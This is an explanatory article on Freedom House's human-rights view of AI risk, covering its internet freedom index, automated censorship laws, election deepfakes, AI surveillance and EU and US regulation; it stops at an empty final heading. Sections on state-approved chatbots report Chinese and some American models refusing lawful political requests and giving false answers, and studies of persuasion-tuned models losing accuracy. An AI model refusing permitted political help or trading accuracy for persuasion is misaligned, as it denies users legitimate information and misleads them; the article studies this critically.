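# Freedom House's human-rights view of AI risk and its place in AI governance debates

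## Freedom House, its internet freedom index and the 2023 report on AI

Freedom House is a nonprofit research and advocacy organisation in Washington, D.C., that rates countries on how free their people are. It dates from October 1941, and its first honorary chairs were Eleanor Roosevelt and the Republican politician Wendell Willkie. Its best-known product is *Freedom in the World*, an annual rating of political rights and civil liberties. A second annual study, *Freedom on the Net*, scores each country's internet freedom from 0 (least free) to 100 (most free). Each edition covers the twelve months from June to May, which Freedom House calls the coverage period.

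The thirteenth edition, published in October 2023, focused on artificial intelligence. In *The Repressive Power of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Allie Funk, Adrian Shahbaz and Kian Vesteinsson of Freedom House's research staff argued that AI was already strengthening digital repression. Digital repression is the use of digital technology by those in power to censor, watch, mislead or punish people.

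Much of the public argument about AI that year concerned existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently destroys humanity's prospects. Funk and colleagues did not want that argument to overshadow present harms, those caused by AI systems already in use. The two concerns reflect different views of what AI governance is for. On the safety framing, it should focus on preventing severe accidents, misuse or loss of control from the most capable models. On the human-rights framing, governments should judge and regulate AI by its effects on rights that international law recognises, such as free expression and privacy. Freedom House has held the human-rights view since long before it wrote about AI.

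### How the index produces a score

The scoring method appears in the booklet edition of Freedom House's *The Repressive Power of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Its standards come from international human rights law, above all Article 19 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which protects free expression. Researchers answer 21 questions about each country. Five concern obstacles to access, such as poor infrastructure, high prices and deliberate shutdowns. Eight concern limits on content, including blocked websites, forced deletions and state manipulation of online debate. The last eight concern violations of user rights, from arrests and surveillance to physical attacks. Each question carries between three and six points, with more points meaning more freedom. A country that scores 70 or above is rated Free, 40 to 69 Partly Free, and anything lower Not Free. Of the 70 countries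 studied in 2023, 17 were Free, 32 Partly Free and 21 Not Free.

Freedom House recruits at least one outside researcher or organisation for each country and trains them in the method. They draft a report and then attend a regional meeting, where participants criticise and adjust the draft scores using written coding guidelines. Staff edit and fact-check the reports, then review all the scores once more to keep them comparable. More than 85 analysts and advisers took part in 2023. The researchers for 19 countries, including China, Russia, India and Saudi Arabia, asked to stay anonymous.

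Iran and India show how the points add up in the 2023 edition. The figures for Iran come from Freedom House's country report *Iran*, and the others come from the equivalent report on India.

| Group of questions | Maximum | Iran | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles to access | 25 | 6 | 13 |
| Limits on content | 35 | 4 | 20 |
| Violations of user rights | 40 | 1 | 17 |
| Total | 100 | 11 | 50 |

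Iran scored 11 points, and only China (9) and Myanmar (10) scored lower. Five of Iran's points came from the infrastructure question, because connections have slowly improved with state investment. It got no points for freedom from shutdowns, the independence of its regulators or surveillance. Its one point for user rights came from the question on anonymity and encryption. Iranian law could be read as a ban on encryption, but the authorities seldom enforce it that way. India scored 50 and is rated Partly Free.

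### The amplifier argument

Funk and colleagues describe AI as "an amplifier of digital repression". Their central claim, called "the amplifier argument" here, is that AI makes existing repression faster, cheaper and more effective but is not a new kind of threat.

The argument starts with what governments were already doing online before chatbots: blocking websites, jailing people for their posts and paying commentators to flood discussions with praise for the authorities. People did much of this work, which limited its scale, because a censor can read only so many posts in a day and a police officer can recognise only so many faces in a crowd.

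AI increases the capacity for online censorship, disinformation and surveillance. A law that gives a platform a day to take down banned material in effect obliges the company to automate, because only automated systems can search fast enough to comply. Generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request, makes false material easier to produce, and existing networks of paid commentators can then distribute it. Surveillance software searches social media for signs of dissent and matches facial scans against large datasets to identify protesters.

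AI also makes censorship harder to see. People who try to open a blocked website know that something is wrong, but few notice when an algorithm removes a post, and those who do may blame the platform instead of the ministry behind it. Funk and colleagues connect this with what political scientists call the digital dictator's dilemma, in which an undemocratic leader has to weigh the benefits of online controls against public anger at them. Censorship that nobody notices provokes little anger, so the leader can censor more. The word "amplifier" describes this effect least well, because hiding censorship from citizens removes a check on the government's power, which is a bigger change than deleting more posts. Lower visibility may be the most important change on Funk and colleagues' list, though they present it as one more gain in efficiency.

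An infographic in Freedom House's booklet lists six rights that AI threatens. Systems that pool personal data and infer sensitive facts from it threaten privacy. Automated content removal threatens free expression, as does self-censorship by people who suspect that software is watching them. Generated falsehoods and incendiary posts reduce access to information by crowding out reliable reporting. Facial recognition at protests exposes people to arrest for exercising their freedom of assembly and association. Mass monitoring undermines due process by treating everybody as a possible wrongdoer without probable cause. Models can undermine nondiscrimination by reproducing the bias in their training data.

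The last step in the argument is that if AI intensifies old problems, old solutions should still work, and governments should finally adopt them: limits on the data that companies collect, reform of surveillance and censorship law, platform responsibility and better information literacy. Funk and colleagues point to the past decade of internet policy, in which democracies relied too heavily on companies to regulate themselves and left users exposed. They qualify this by saying that the old solutions apply "to the extent that AI simply exacerbates existing problems". Someone who expects AI to do things that no censor or secret police could ever have done therefore has reason to doubt that privacy law and platform rules will be enough. The evidence from 2022 and 2023 could not settle this, since the first popular chatbots had only just appeared.

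Funk and colleagues were also cautious about how far AI had advanced. Internet shutdowns, website blocking and arrests for online speech all remained widespread, the last two at record levels. Their clearest example is Iran, where protests spread in September 2022 after Jina Mahsa Amini, a young Kurdish woman, died in police custody. The volume of dissent overwhelmed a technically advanced censorship system, and the authorities resorted to cutting internet access. Funk and colleagues expected blunt methods to survive because automated filters may struggle with the surge of unexpected material that an uprising produces.

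Chatbots may also give people in authoritarian states indirect access to material those states suppress, because developers train chatbots on data from the global internet, which includes that material. Funk and colleagues add that AI can help people monitor elections and document human rights abuses. They expected repressive governments to act against chatbots quickly, as those governments had against social media.

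### Whether the scores can show an effect of AI

Freedom House linked AI to the index most directly in its press release *Advances in Artificial Intelligence Are Amplifying a Crisis for Human Rights Online* (2023), which said that innovations in AI "contributed to" the thirteenth consecutive yearly decline in global internet freedom. AI may have contributed to the decline, but the index cannot establish that it did.

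None of the 21 scored questions in Freedom House's checklist is about AI. The term appears once, in one of ten subquestions under the question on state surveillance, which covers whether state bodies use AI to monitor people online without appropriate oversight. Two other subquestions touch on automation: one on technology that automates censorship, the other on automated systems that spread favoured narratives or smears. Subquestions guide the researchers but carry no points. If a government introduced AI surveillance nationwide, its country might lose a point, or none, and readers could not tell from the published score which consideration had changed it.

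The written explanations help more, and they mostly point elsewhere. Iran had the largest decline of 2023, five points, and Freedom House gives a reason for each:

- The authorities disrupted connections during the protests.
- State "cyberbattalions" manipulated online opinion.
- Arrests for protest-related posts increased, and the state executed people in part for their online content.
- Investigations showed that the authorities could intercept users' data, get into encrypted communications and track phones.
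- Security forces used lethal violence and torture to silence internet users.

Freedom House did not cite AI as a reason for Iran's lower score, though its discussion of surveillance mentions reports that Iran was using facial recognition to find women who broke the hijab laws. The next-largest declines also came from familiar methods. In the Philippines, the government blocked news sites and made people register SIM cards under their real names. Belarus and Nicaragua imposed long prison terms for online speech, and in Costa Rica the health minister had paid someone to harass journalists.

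Iran's score on each of those five questions fell from one point to zero, and it now has zero on 15 of the 21. Its surveillance score cannot fall any further, however much AI its police add. Another problem with the index, therefore, is that it is least sensitive in the most repressive states, where AI should do serious damage if the amplifier argument is right.

Generative AI probably did not play a large role in the decline of internet freedom, because ChatGPT and Google's Bard both appeared during the thirteenth coverage period and cannot explain the twelve declines before it. Older forms of AI could have played some part. Scores on the index's question about content manipulation have fallen further over ten years than scores on any other question, and bots and recommendation algorithms helped spread that content. But Funk and colleagues say that humans still do much of that work.

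Freedom House compiled its figures on AI separately from its internet freedom scores, and they do not affect those scores. Its staff identified several ways in which AI had worsened digital repression, then looked for examples across all 70 countries, drawing partly on the country reports and partly on outside sources such as the AI Incident Database. The essay's main counts come from this search, including the finding that people used generative AI to distort political or social information in at least 16 countries. A country counts the same whether it had one doctored audio clip or a national campaign, and Funk and colleagues give no earlier figures for comparison. The counts are evidence that AI was used for repression in many places, but they cannot show that it made any country less free than it would otherwise have been.

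### Critics, donors and a smaller index

Academic criticism of Freedom House has centred on *Freedom in the World*. In January 2016, the journalist Ilya Lozovsky summarised the criticisms as weak concepts, opaque data collection, oversimplified results and a neoliberal bias, but he still thought the picture the ratings give was indispensable. Outside the Beltway's *United States Less Democratic Than it Used to Be* quotes his summary.

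Some of this also applies to *Freedom on the Net*. Experts judge whether self-censorship in a country merits one point or two out of four, and training and review meetings can make their judgements more consistent but can't turn them into measurements. Anonymity protects researchers from their governments, but it also prevents outsiders from asking who they are and what they might favour. However, Freedom House published long country reports with footnotes in 2023 and explained changes in score, so readers who disagreed could see which claims they disputed. Outsiders can also use network measurements to check some of the underlying facts, such as a shutdown or a blocked website.

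Critics suspect that Freedom House rates US allies too favourably because of its reliance on US government funding. According to Wikipedia's article *Freedom House*, as it stood in 2022, US government grants supplied 66% of the organisation's funding in 2006 and 86% in 2016. In *Testing for a Political Bias in Freedom House Democracy Scores*, Steiner compared its democracy ratings with several alternative indices and tested statistically whether countries' ties to the United States could explain the differences. He found consistent evidence of a substantial bias for the years before 1989. For the later period, the estimates were less consistent and suggested a smaller bias.

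The other indices in Steiner's test have their own errors, so a gap between two ratings does not by itself show which is wrong. Steiner studied the democracy ratings, and his result does not necessarily apply to an internet index with different questions. It is still a reason for caution when comparing a US ally and a US adversary whose scores are a few points apart.

Freedom House replies that donors do not influence its research priorities, findings or recommendations. The donors to the 2023 edition were Amazon, Google, Verizon, the US State Department's Bureau of Democracy, Human Rights, and Labor, the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the Dutch Postcode Lottery, the Hurford Foundation, the Internet Society, Lilly Endowment and the New York Community Trust. The US government and two large AI companies therefore helped fund a study that rated the United States and recommended rules for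 AI companies.

The report's contents give some support to the claim of independence. Funk and colleagues criticised Google and Amazon's Twitch for cutting staff who worked on areas such as content moderation and AI ethics, opposed an American ban on TikTok and called for binding law where companies preferred voluntary commitments. The United States scored 76, level with Georgia, and Saudi Arabia and Egypt, both American partners, were rated Not Free. But even a low score may be too generous, and a statement about donors does not rule out that analysts share Washington's outlook, which would produce Steiner's pattern without anyone applying pressure.

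Freedom House's dependence on one government became a practical problem in 2025, when the United States froze foreign aid and withdrew its funding. The October 2026 edition covers 38 countries, after Freedom House paused its work on 34 others. Vesteinsson (2026), in *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet*, gives no reason for the pause, though the note announcing it includes a request for donations. Freedom House chose the 38 to cover a range of regions, regime types and forms of internet control. Vesteinsson reports a sixteenth consecutive global decline, with conditions worse in 16 countries and better in 8, but a fair comparison with earlier years would have to use the same 38 countries throughout. Counts of countries where governments use AI in a particular way will also tend to be lower than in 2023 simply because the index covers fewer countries. Freedom House's work is also harder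 to check. In 2023 anyone could download the scores and the data behind the AI essay as spreadsheets, but readers now have to request the data, and the country reports are abridged.

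## The evidence: automated censorship, state-approved chatbots and AI in elections

Three counts support most of the factual claims in the 2023 essay. In at least 22 of the 70 countries, laws required platforms to use automated systems to remove content, either explicitly or by setting very short deadlines. In at least 16, people used generative AI to distort information. In at least 47, pro-government commentators covertly manipulated online discussion, twice as many as a decade earlier. Only the second count measures the use of AI, since the first counts countries with such laws and the third mostly reflects the work of people. Funk and colleagues give 22 in the booklet and the body of the essay, but the online summary of findings has 21.

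### Automated censorship

In early 2023, Indian authorities ordered YouTube and Twitter to restrict access within India to a BBC documentary. The film covered communal violence in Gujarat when Narendra Modi, now prime minister, was the state's chief minister. Blocking the original upload does little if viewers can post copies. According to Funk and colleagues, India's Information Technology Rules require large platforms to scan automatically for other posts that share content officials have ordered removed.

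Finding copies is one of the easier jobs for such software. The company can compute a compact digital fingerprint of the banned video and compare every new upload with it. Exact copies match immediately. Cropped or dubbed clips, and copies filmed off a screen, need looser matching, which also catches more legitimate material, such as a news report that shows a few seconds of the video.

Funk and colleagues slightly overstate the legal duty. Under rule 4(4) of the 2021 text, large platforms "shall endeavour" to deploy such tools, with human oversight, against material "exactly identical" to what they have already taken down. But a platform that breaks the rules can lose its legal protection from liability for users' posts, so few companies will treat the duty as optional. The example shows how the mechanism works, but Funk and colleagues do not say how many posts the software removed in this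 case.

In Vietnam, regulations from August 2022 allow the Ministry of Public Security to block any platform that fails to remove "toxic" content within a day of being told to. Officials have since explicitly demanded that companies use AI for this. The software has to estimate whether a new post resembles earlier ones that the government disliked, because "toxic" is too vague a category to fingerprint. A company that could be blocked nationwide has good reason to delete the doubtful cases. Funk and colleagues add that these systems make more errors with slang and with languages other than English.

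The count of 22 doesn't distinguish between enforced and unenforced laws. Nigeria, for example, introduced a code in October 2022 that gives companies 48 hours to remove content after a government agency notifies them, but Funk and colleagues could not tell how far the authorities had enforced it after a new president took office in 2023. In February 2026, India cut the time for removing material flagged by the authorities from 36 hours to 3, as part of new rules mainly about labelling AI-generated content. Vesteinsson reports concern in Indian civil society that platforms will remove independent journalism and satire because they have no time to assess it.

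Automation can hide the state's role in censorship because the software removes posts that no official has seen. A court then has no specific order to review, a journalist has none to obtain, and the ministry can truthfully say that it didn't ask for that post to be removed. India's rule prescribes a notice telling users that the platform identified the material. Funk and colleagues suggest that users then blame the company, which is plausible, but they offer no survey or experiment to show it.

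### State-approved chatbots

Chatbots allow control at an earlier stage, since their developers can restrict what the software will write. In February 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release, Chinese regulators ordered the technology companies Tencent and Ant Group to keep it off their services. Apple removed more than 100 similar apps from its Chinese store. Chinese companies offered their own chatbots, including Ernie Bot from the search company Baidu. Funk and colleagues reported that the training data for such products must meet the Communist Party's definitions of "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity." Chinese chatbots refused to discuss Tiananmen Square and repeated the party's claims about Taiwan.

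*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) explains how the rules work. Under measures that took effect in August 2023, developers must ensure that their training data are lawful and that the output upholds "core socialist values". Before a service that could influence public opinion is released, it must undergo a security assessment and be filed with the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator. Developers must also screen out illegal content and retrain models that produce it. The regulator audits models' answers to politically sensitive questions. During a campaign from April to July 2025, it had companies drop questionable data sources and improve their filters.

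Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, asking each question in 100 separate conversations. They took the questions from events that censors had suppressed on social media, from Human Rights Watch reports and from Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. The table shows how often the models refused to answer when asked in Chinese.

| Model | Year tested | Share of prompts refused |
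|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan (China) | 2023 | 60% |
| DeepSeek (China) | 2025 | 36% |
| Ernie Bot (China) | 2023 | 32% |
| ChatGLM (China) | 2023 | 10% |
| Five American models | 2023 and 2025 | 0% to 2.8% |

The questions were chosen largely for their sensitivity, so Ernie probably refuses fewer than 32% of political questions in general. False answers are also a problem. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. Someone who had never heard of Liu might believe this answer, whereas after a refusal they would at least know that something was missing.

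Censored training data could produce some of these gaps without any instruction to the developer, because decades of deletions have removed many events from the Chinese-language web. If that were the whole explanation, Chinese models should do much better in English. They refused less often in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. The two groups were also closer on 30 less sensitive topics, which suggests that Chinese models are not simply weaker or more cautious. ChatGLM, released before the 2023 measures, refused least of the Chinese models, though its academic origins may explain that. Pan and Xu do not claim to have shown that regulation caused the refusals.

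Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, ran a more tightly controlled test on newer models. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the city names and the word for the government, so that the same request could concern Beijing, Washington or an invented town. Chinese models refused substantially more often when the request concerned China, a difference that general caution cannot explain. They also refused to help mobilise people more often than they refused to help express an opinion, even when the mobilisation supported the government.

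Earlier research on Chinese social media found a similar priority. Censors left much criticism online but removed posts that could bring crowds together. The models also refused some plain criticism, although they could tell it from organising when asked to classify the requests. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because a government learns from complaints and has an interest in tolerating some of them, while a developer gets no such benefit and risks punishment for permitting too much. Chatbots may therefore censor more broadly than human censors do, which goes somewhat beyond amplifying existing censorship.

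One test in the same study gave weaker evidence. The gap between Chinese and American models' refusal rates was 18.4 percentage points larger for political requests than for other harmful requests, but with only eight models the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.243). It disappeared when Liu and colleagues left out GPT-4o and Gemini. This doesn't contradict Pan and Xu, because the political requests in this test involved abuses such as rigging elections or planning a coup, which American developers also have reason to block.

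By 2025, Freedom House's concern had widened from China to sovereign AI, meaning AI models, data and computing that a government seeks to keep under national control. Vesteinsson and Baker (2025) warned in *An Uncertain Future for the Global Internet* that authoritarian governments could build censorship into such systems. In Thailand, which heavily censors criticism of its monarchy, a state agency is developing a model trained to understand "Thai context and culture". Russia and Belarus announced joint plans for AI based on "fundamental and traditional values". Iran's national AI platform is meant to keep working even if the country disconnects completely from the global internet, which would leave Iranians with few foreign sources to check its answers against.

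Vesteinsson and Baker accept that governments also have good reasons to invest in domestic AI, such as serving local languages, and note that many "sovereign" projects depend on American or Chinese equipment. Their warning is mostly a forecast, and they don't show, for instance, that the Thai model censors anything. The best evidence of censorship comes from Russia. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that GigaChat and YandexGPT very often refused to answer when users asked about political figures in Russian, though some refusals may simply mean that the model didn't recognise a name.

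A state may benefit from such restrictions without having its own model. AP's *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports on a study by Meta's Oversight Board. The study found that Claude, the chatbot of the American company Anthropic, would make a pamphlet criticising Donald Trump or King Charles III, but not one criticising Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or China's leader. The training behind these refusals could have aimed at caution rather than censorship, but a Thai dissident would still be refused the pamphlet.

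### AI in elections

Funk and colleagues wrote in 2023 that generative AI "threatens to supercharge online disinformation campaigns". They based this warning on cases from 16 countries. In Nigeria, a manipulated audio clip appeared to implicate an opposition candidate in a plan to rig the 2023 presidential election. In the United States, a campaign video mixed three real photographs with three fabricated images of Trump embracing Anthony Fauci, who had led the federal response to COVID-19. Pakistan's former prime minister Imran Khan shared an AI-generated video of a woman facing riot police to suggest that the country's women stood with him against the military. Funk and colleagues thought 16 was probably an undercount because researchers often cannot tell whether AI produced something.

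In early 2023, Venezuelan state media distributed videos of newsreaders from House of News Español, a channel that did not exist. Freedom House's essay originally said that Synthesia, a company whose software generates video presenters, had created the broadcast. On November 21, 2023, Freedom House corrected the essay to say that Synthesia's clients had made it with the company's tool, in what Synthesia called a violation of its terms of service. The videos are still an example of AI propaganda, but the company's fault, if any, was failing to prevent misuse.

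Fakes can also discredit true material, an effect researchers call the liar's dividend. In April 2023, recordings leaked of Palanivel Thiagarajan, a senior politician in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, disparaging his colleagues. He said the recordings were machine-generated, but independent researchers concluded that at least one was authentic. Misleading video doesn't require AI, however. In Turkey's 2023 election, a widely shared video was spliced together from ordinary clips to suggest that an outlawed Kurdish militant group supported the opposition candidate.

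A year later, after many more elections, Freedom House reported much less damage than "supercharge" had implied. Funk, Vesteinsson and Baker (2024), in *The Struggle for Trust Online*, concluded from the available evidence that disinformation campaigns using generative AI had "a minimal impact on electoral outcomes". OpenAI had acted against influence campaigns linked to Russia, China, Iran or Israel that used ChatGPT, and none had attracted much engagement. The European Digital Media Observatory, a fact-checking network set up by the EU, found generative AI in only about 4% of the false and misleading narratives it detected in June 2024, the month of the European Parliament elections.

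Neither finding rules out a larger effect. The 4% is a share of the narratives that fact-checkers found, and one convincing fake could reach more voters than dozens of obscure ones. Funk and colleagues described a major gap in research on such campaigns in 2024. The gap was getting harder to close because Meta had shut down CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking posts on Facebook and Instagram, and X had banned nearly all automated data collection. Funk and colleagues had better evidence for older methods. Governments restricted online information in 25 of the 41 countries that held or prepared for national elections, and pro-government commentators were active in 21.

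Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan independently reached a similar view in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024). They examined 78 cases of AI use in elections from *Wired* magazine's database and found no intent to deceive in half of them. Some campaigns had used AI to translate speeches or to reach voters in other ordinary ways. For the deceptive cases, they estimated that similar material would have cost little to produce without AI. This is an objection to the amplifier argument as applied to elections, because cheaper production matters little if production was already cheap and the hard part is getting people to see a falsehood and believe it.

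Experiments from 2025 raise the question again for conversational AI. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* describes tests in which almost 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 language models. The researchers measured participants' attitudes after the conversations and checked the models' factual claims. Models were more persuasive when they included more information, and additional training for persuasion increased their persuasiveness by up to about half. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

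*Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) tested this during real campaigns. Before the 2024 US presidential election, talking with a model that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about 10 points. These effects are large compared with those of political advertising, but the participants had agreed to take part in a study. A campaign would have to find voters willing to hold a long conversation with its chatbot.

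The finding of minimal impact in 2024 therefore still looks right for that year's fake videos and automated posts, but it can't be extended to persuasive chatbots. The greater risk may come from assistants that people already use every day, because whoever controls one already has an audience. A government that approves the country's chatbots is well placed to exploit this, although no experiment has yet measured whether a state-controlled assistant changes its users' political views.

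Freedom House still makes the narrower claim that AI makes influence operations cheaper. In 2025 Vesteinsson and Baker cited a network of automated accounts in Ghana that spread ChatGPT-written messages supporting the governing party before the December 2024 election, in which the party lost the presidency.

### AI surveillance and protest

Surveillance is central to Freedom House's 2023 argument, and four of the six rights in its infographic are partly or wholly about being watched. The essay describes what AI surveillance can do to protesters, but it has no section on the subject and doesn't report how many governments use it that way, although it gives country counts for censorship and disinformation.

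The strongest causal evidence comes from *AI-tocracy*, a study by the economists Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), which combines data on Chinese government contracts for facial recognition with reports of local unrest. Local authorities bought more of the technology after protests, which makes its effect hard to isolate because the places with the most cameras are also those with the most discontent. *AI-tocracy* therefore uses variation in the weather, which affects whether people go out to protest but does not depend on police budgets. Weather that favoured protest led to a smaller increase in unrest in places that had bought more facial recognition.

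This supports the amplifier argument better than any of Freedom House's counts, because it estimates how much protest there would have been with less AI. But the contracts show what police bought but not how they used it, and news-based data miss protests that nobody reported. A police force that invests in facial recognition may become more effective in other ways at the same time.

The result may not apply in countries with less capable police or larger uprisings. Iran reportedly had facial recognition too, but when protests spread across the country in January 2026, the authorities killed thousands of people, imprisoned around 50,000 and shut down nearly all internet access for 20 days, according to Vesteinsson.

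## The rules Freedom House asked for and what became of them

For a decade, democracies had relied on social media companies to regulate themselves, but by 2023 Funk and colleagues thought the companies were giving up on self-regulation. The most dramatic staff cuts came at Twitter (now X), which dismissed experts on trust and safety and on human rights after Elon Musk bought it in October 2022. A new owner or a bad year can end a voluntary commitment. When seven AI companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, made voluntary promises to the White House in July 2023, Funk and colleagues therefore called self-regulation a starting point and asked for binding law.

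They wanted governments to require:

- transparency about how companies design, test and use AI products, and with what effects
- independent audits
- human rights impact assessments
- notice to people when an automated system is making decisions about them, with a clear explanation
- review by a human as an alternative to an automated decision, for example when a platform removes a post
- a way to appeal and obtain redress
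- labels on AI-generated media

Civil society groups would help write the rules, and regulators would get enough money and expertise to enforce them. Requiring notice of removals is the most important rule for countering hidden censorship, because people can't appeal a removal they don't know about.

In 2023, Freedom House asked companies to attach a cryptographic signature to AI-generated files so that software could verify where they came from. Freedom House's *Policy Recommendations* (2025) is more cautious about such labels. It still supports them but says they are no "silver-bullet solution", and warns that records of a file's origin could expose human rights defenders. For example, an activist who films police violence may not want the video to carry information about who made it.

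### What an impact assessment involves

A human rights impact assessment is a documented study of whose rights a system may affect, how badly, and what will be done about it. Freedom House describes four steps for governments: identify the main risks, let the affected communities comment, write and carry out a plan to reduce the risks, and later evaluate whether it worked.

Suppose a city's police force wants facial recognition cameras. It would work out who would pass them, including people on their way to a protest or a mosque, and ask those people what worries them. It would also test whether the software makes more mistakes with some groups than with others. At this stage, the force might decide not to buy the cameras. If it went ahead, its plan might forbid their use at demonstrations and require an officer to check every match before anyone is stopped. A year later, the force would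 count the wrongful stops and check whether officers had followed the limits.

Assessments have an obvious weakness because the organisation that wants the system usually carries them out. They can become a formality unless outsiders can read and challenge the results, which is a good reason to require independent audits as well.

### What Europe and the United States did

Funk and colleagues made several specific requests of European and American lawmakers.

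| Request in 2023 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| EU: label AI-generated media | In law; duties began in August 2026 |
| EU: fundamental rights impact assessments | In law for some users of high-risk systems; postponed to December 2027 |
| EU: ban facial recognition and predictive policing | Partial bans since February 2025 |
| US: executive order with rights protections | Signed in October 2023, revoked in January 2025 |
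| US: binding rights-based law | No general law |
| US: federal ban on deceptive AI election advertising | Election regulator declined to write a new rule |

The EU's AI Act came closest to what Freedom House wanted. Lawmakers were still negotiating it when the essay appeared, and it became law in 2024. Under Article 50, companies whose systems generate images, audio, video or text must mark the output in a form that software can detect. Anyone who publishes a deepfake (realistic but fabricated media) in the course of their work must disclose that it is artificial. Companies with systems already on the market got a few extra months to comply.

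The Act's rule on impact assessments is much narrower than Freedom House's request. Funk and colleagues wanted companies to assess any use of AI that poses risks to human rights. Article 27 covers only public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance, and it applies only if the system is on the Act's high-risk list. These organizations must describe how they will use the system, whom it could harm and how, who will supervise it, and what they will do if something goes wrong. They must then notify a regulator. They do not have to consult the people affected, although Freedom House included this among its four steps. A company that offers a general chatbot to the public usually has no duty to carry out an assessment, even though chatbots were a large part of the reason for the 2023 essay.

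These assessments were due to begin in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

The bans have large exceptions. Police may not use live facial recognition in public places, except to look for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. Even then, they normally need prior approval from a court or an independent authority. The ban on predictive policing covers predictions that a particular person will commit a crime based only on profiling or personality traits, so software that forecasts where crime will happen remains legal. Police can still run recorded footage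 of a demonstration through facial recognition when investigating an offence. The Act's own safeguards for this are among the postponed duties, which leaves a gap in protection against the identification of protesters, a practice that worried Freedom House.

In the United States, President Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023, a few weeks after the essay. The most concrete protections followed in a March 2024 memorandum from the White House budget office. It told federal agencies to assess AI that could affect people's rights, consult the affected groups, and offer notice and human review, or else stop using the system. These requirements did not bind private companies. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. The replacement memorandum, issued that April, dropped much of the language on discrimination but kept impact assessments, human oversight and appeals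 for "high-impact" federal systems. Funk and colleagues had wanted Congress to put such protections into law, where a president could not revoke them by order.

Congress did not do so, but in 2025 it passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to distribute intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Vesteinsson welcomes the criminal ban but reports that civil society is concerned about the law's removal procedure, in effect since May 2026, because it lacks safeguards against false reports. Funk and colleagues had also asked Congress to stop government agencies from buying personal data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. The House of Representatives passed a bill to do this in April 2024, but the Senate did not pass it.

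The Federal Election Commission decided in September 2024 not to write a rule on AI. It said that the existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies whatever technology a campaign uses. That ban is about candidates who falsely claim to speak for an opponent, and it is unclear how many fake videos it covers. States went further, and at least 19 had passed laws on generative AI in elections by July 2024, according to figures from the Brennan Center for Justice that Funk and colleagues cite. Michigan, for example, requires labels on AI-generated political advertisements and punishes campaigns that use unlabelled ones to deceive voters in the 90 days before an election. Such laws can infringe free expression, and in August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California ban on deceptive election deepfakes for that reason.

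The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has written many of the same demands into a treaty. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature on September 5, 2024, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed that day. It commits states to transparency, oversight, remedies and continuing assessment of risks to human rights. But it exempts national security, lets each state choose how to deal with private companies, and creates no court where individuals can complain. Signing does not bind a state, and the convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. At the start of 2026 it still did not have them.

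### The four tests

While these general frameworks moved slowly, many governments wrote narrower rules for elections. At least 11 of the 41 countries that held or prepared for national elections in the 2024 edition's coverage period issued rules or guidance on campaigns' use of generative AI. Funk and colleagues judged these and other measures on election information by four criteria:

- **Transparency:** whether the government is open about how it makes and carries out decisions.
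- **Civil society engagement:** whether local groups have a meaningful part in them.
- **Independent oversight:** whether a body free of political control applies the rule, under democratic supervision.
- **Human rights standards:** whether the rule complies with international human rights law. A restriction on speech has to be clear, serve a legitimate aim and go no further than necessary.

In its *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI*, the Global Network Initiative says that clarity requires governments to define exactly what they prohibit and let independent courts decide who is responsible. The initiative's members include technology companies and human rights groups.

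The four tests concern respect for rights, so a rule could pass them all without making information more reliable. Funk and colleagues thought many of the measures were too new to judge whether they had that effect. They found the most promising approaches in South Africa, Taiwan and the EU. In South Africa, the public reported suspect posts through a portal, and media, legal and technology experts checked them against narrow definitions. The electoral commission could then refer a post to a court, the platform or the press.

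South Korea banned deepfakes in campaign materials during the 90 days before its April 2024 election, with penalties of up to seven years in prison or a fine of 50 million won (about $39,000). Before that period, campaigns could use AI-generated material if they labelled it. A law Taiwan passed in June 2023 lets candidates report misleading deepfakes of themselves to social media companies, which must remove the deepfakes if technical experts in law enforcement confirm that they are AI-generated.

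Funk and colleagues call Taiwan's approach more proportionate, and the human rights test supports that view. South Korea accepted labels as enough protection 91 days before the vote, so it is hard to see why it needed a ban backed by prison a day later. A total ban may also prohibit material that misleads nobody, such as a candidate's own speech dubbed into another language. Taiwan's law applies to particular items that mislead, and its expert check makes it harder for a politician to suppress an authentic recording by calling it fake.

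The two laws are closer on oversight. South Korea's election regulators, who can order removals, are formally independent of the president. But the government of the time was raiding critical news outlets in a campaign against "fake news", which made it a bad time to create broad new speech offences. In Taiwan the experts work for law enforcement, which answers to the government, but they determine only whether AI made a video. Elected legislatures passed both laws, so the transparency test barely distinguishes them.

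### AI rules as tools of censorship

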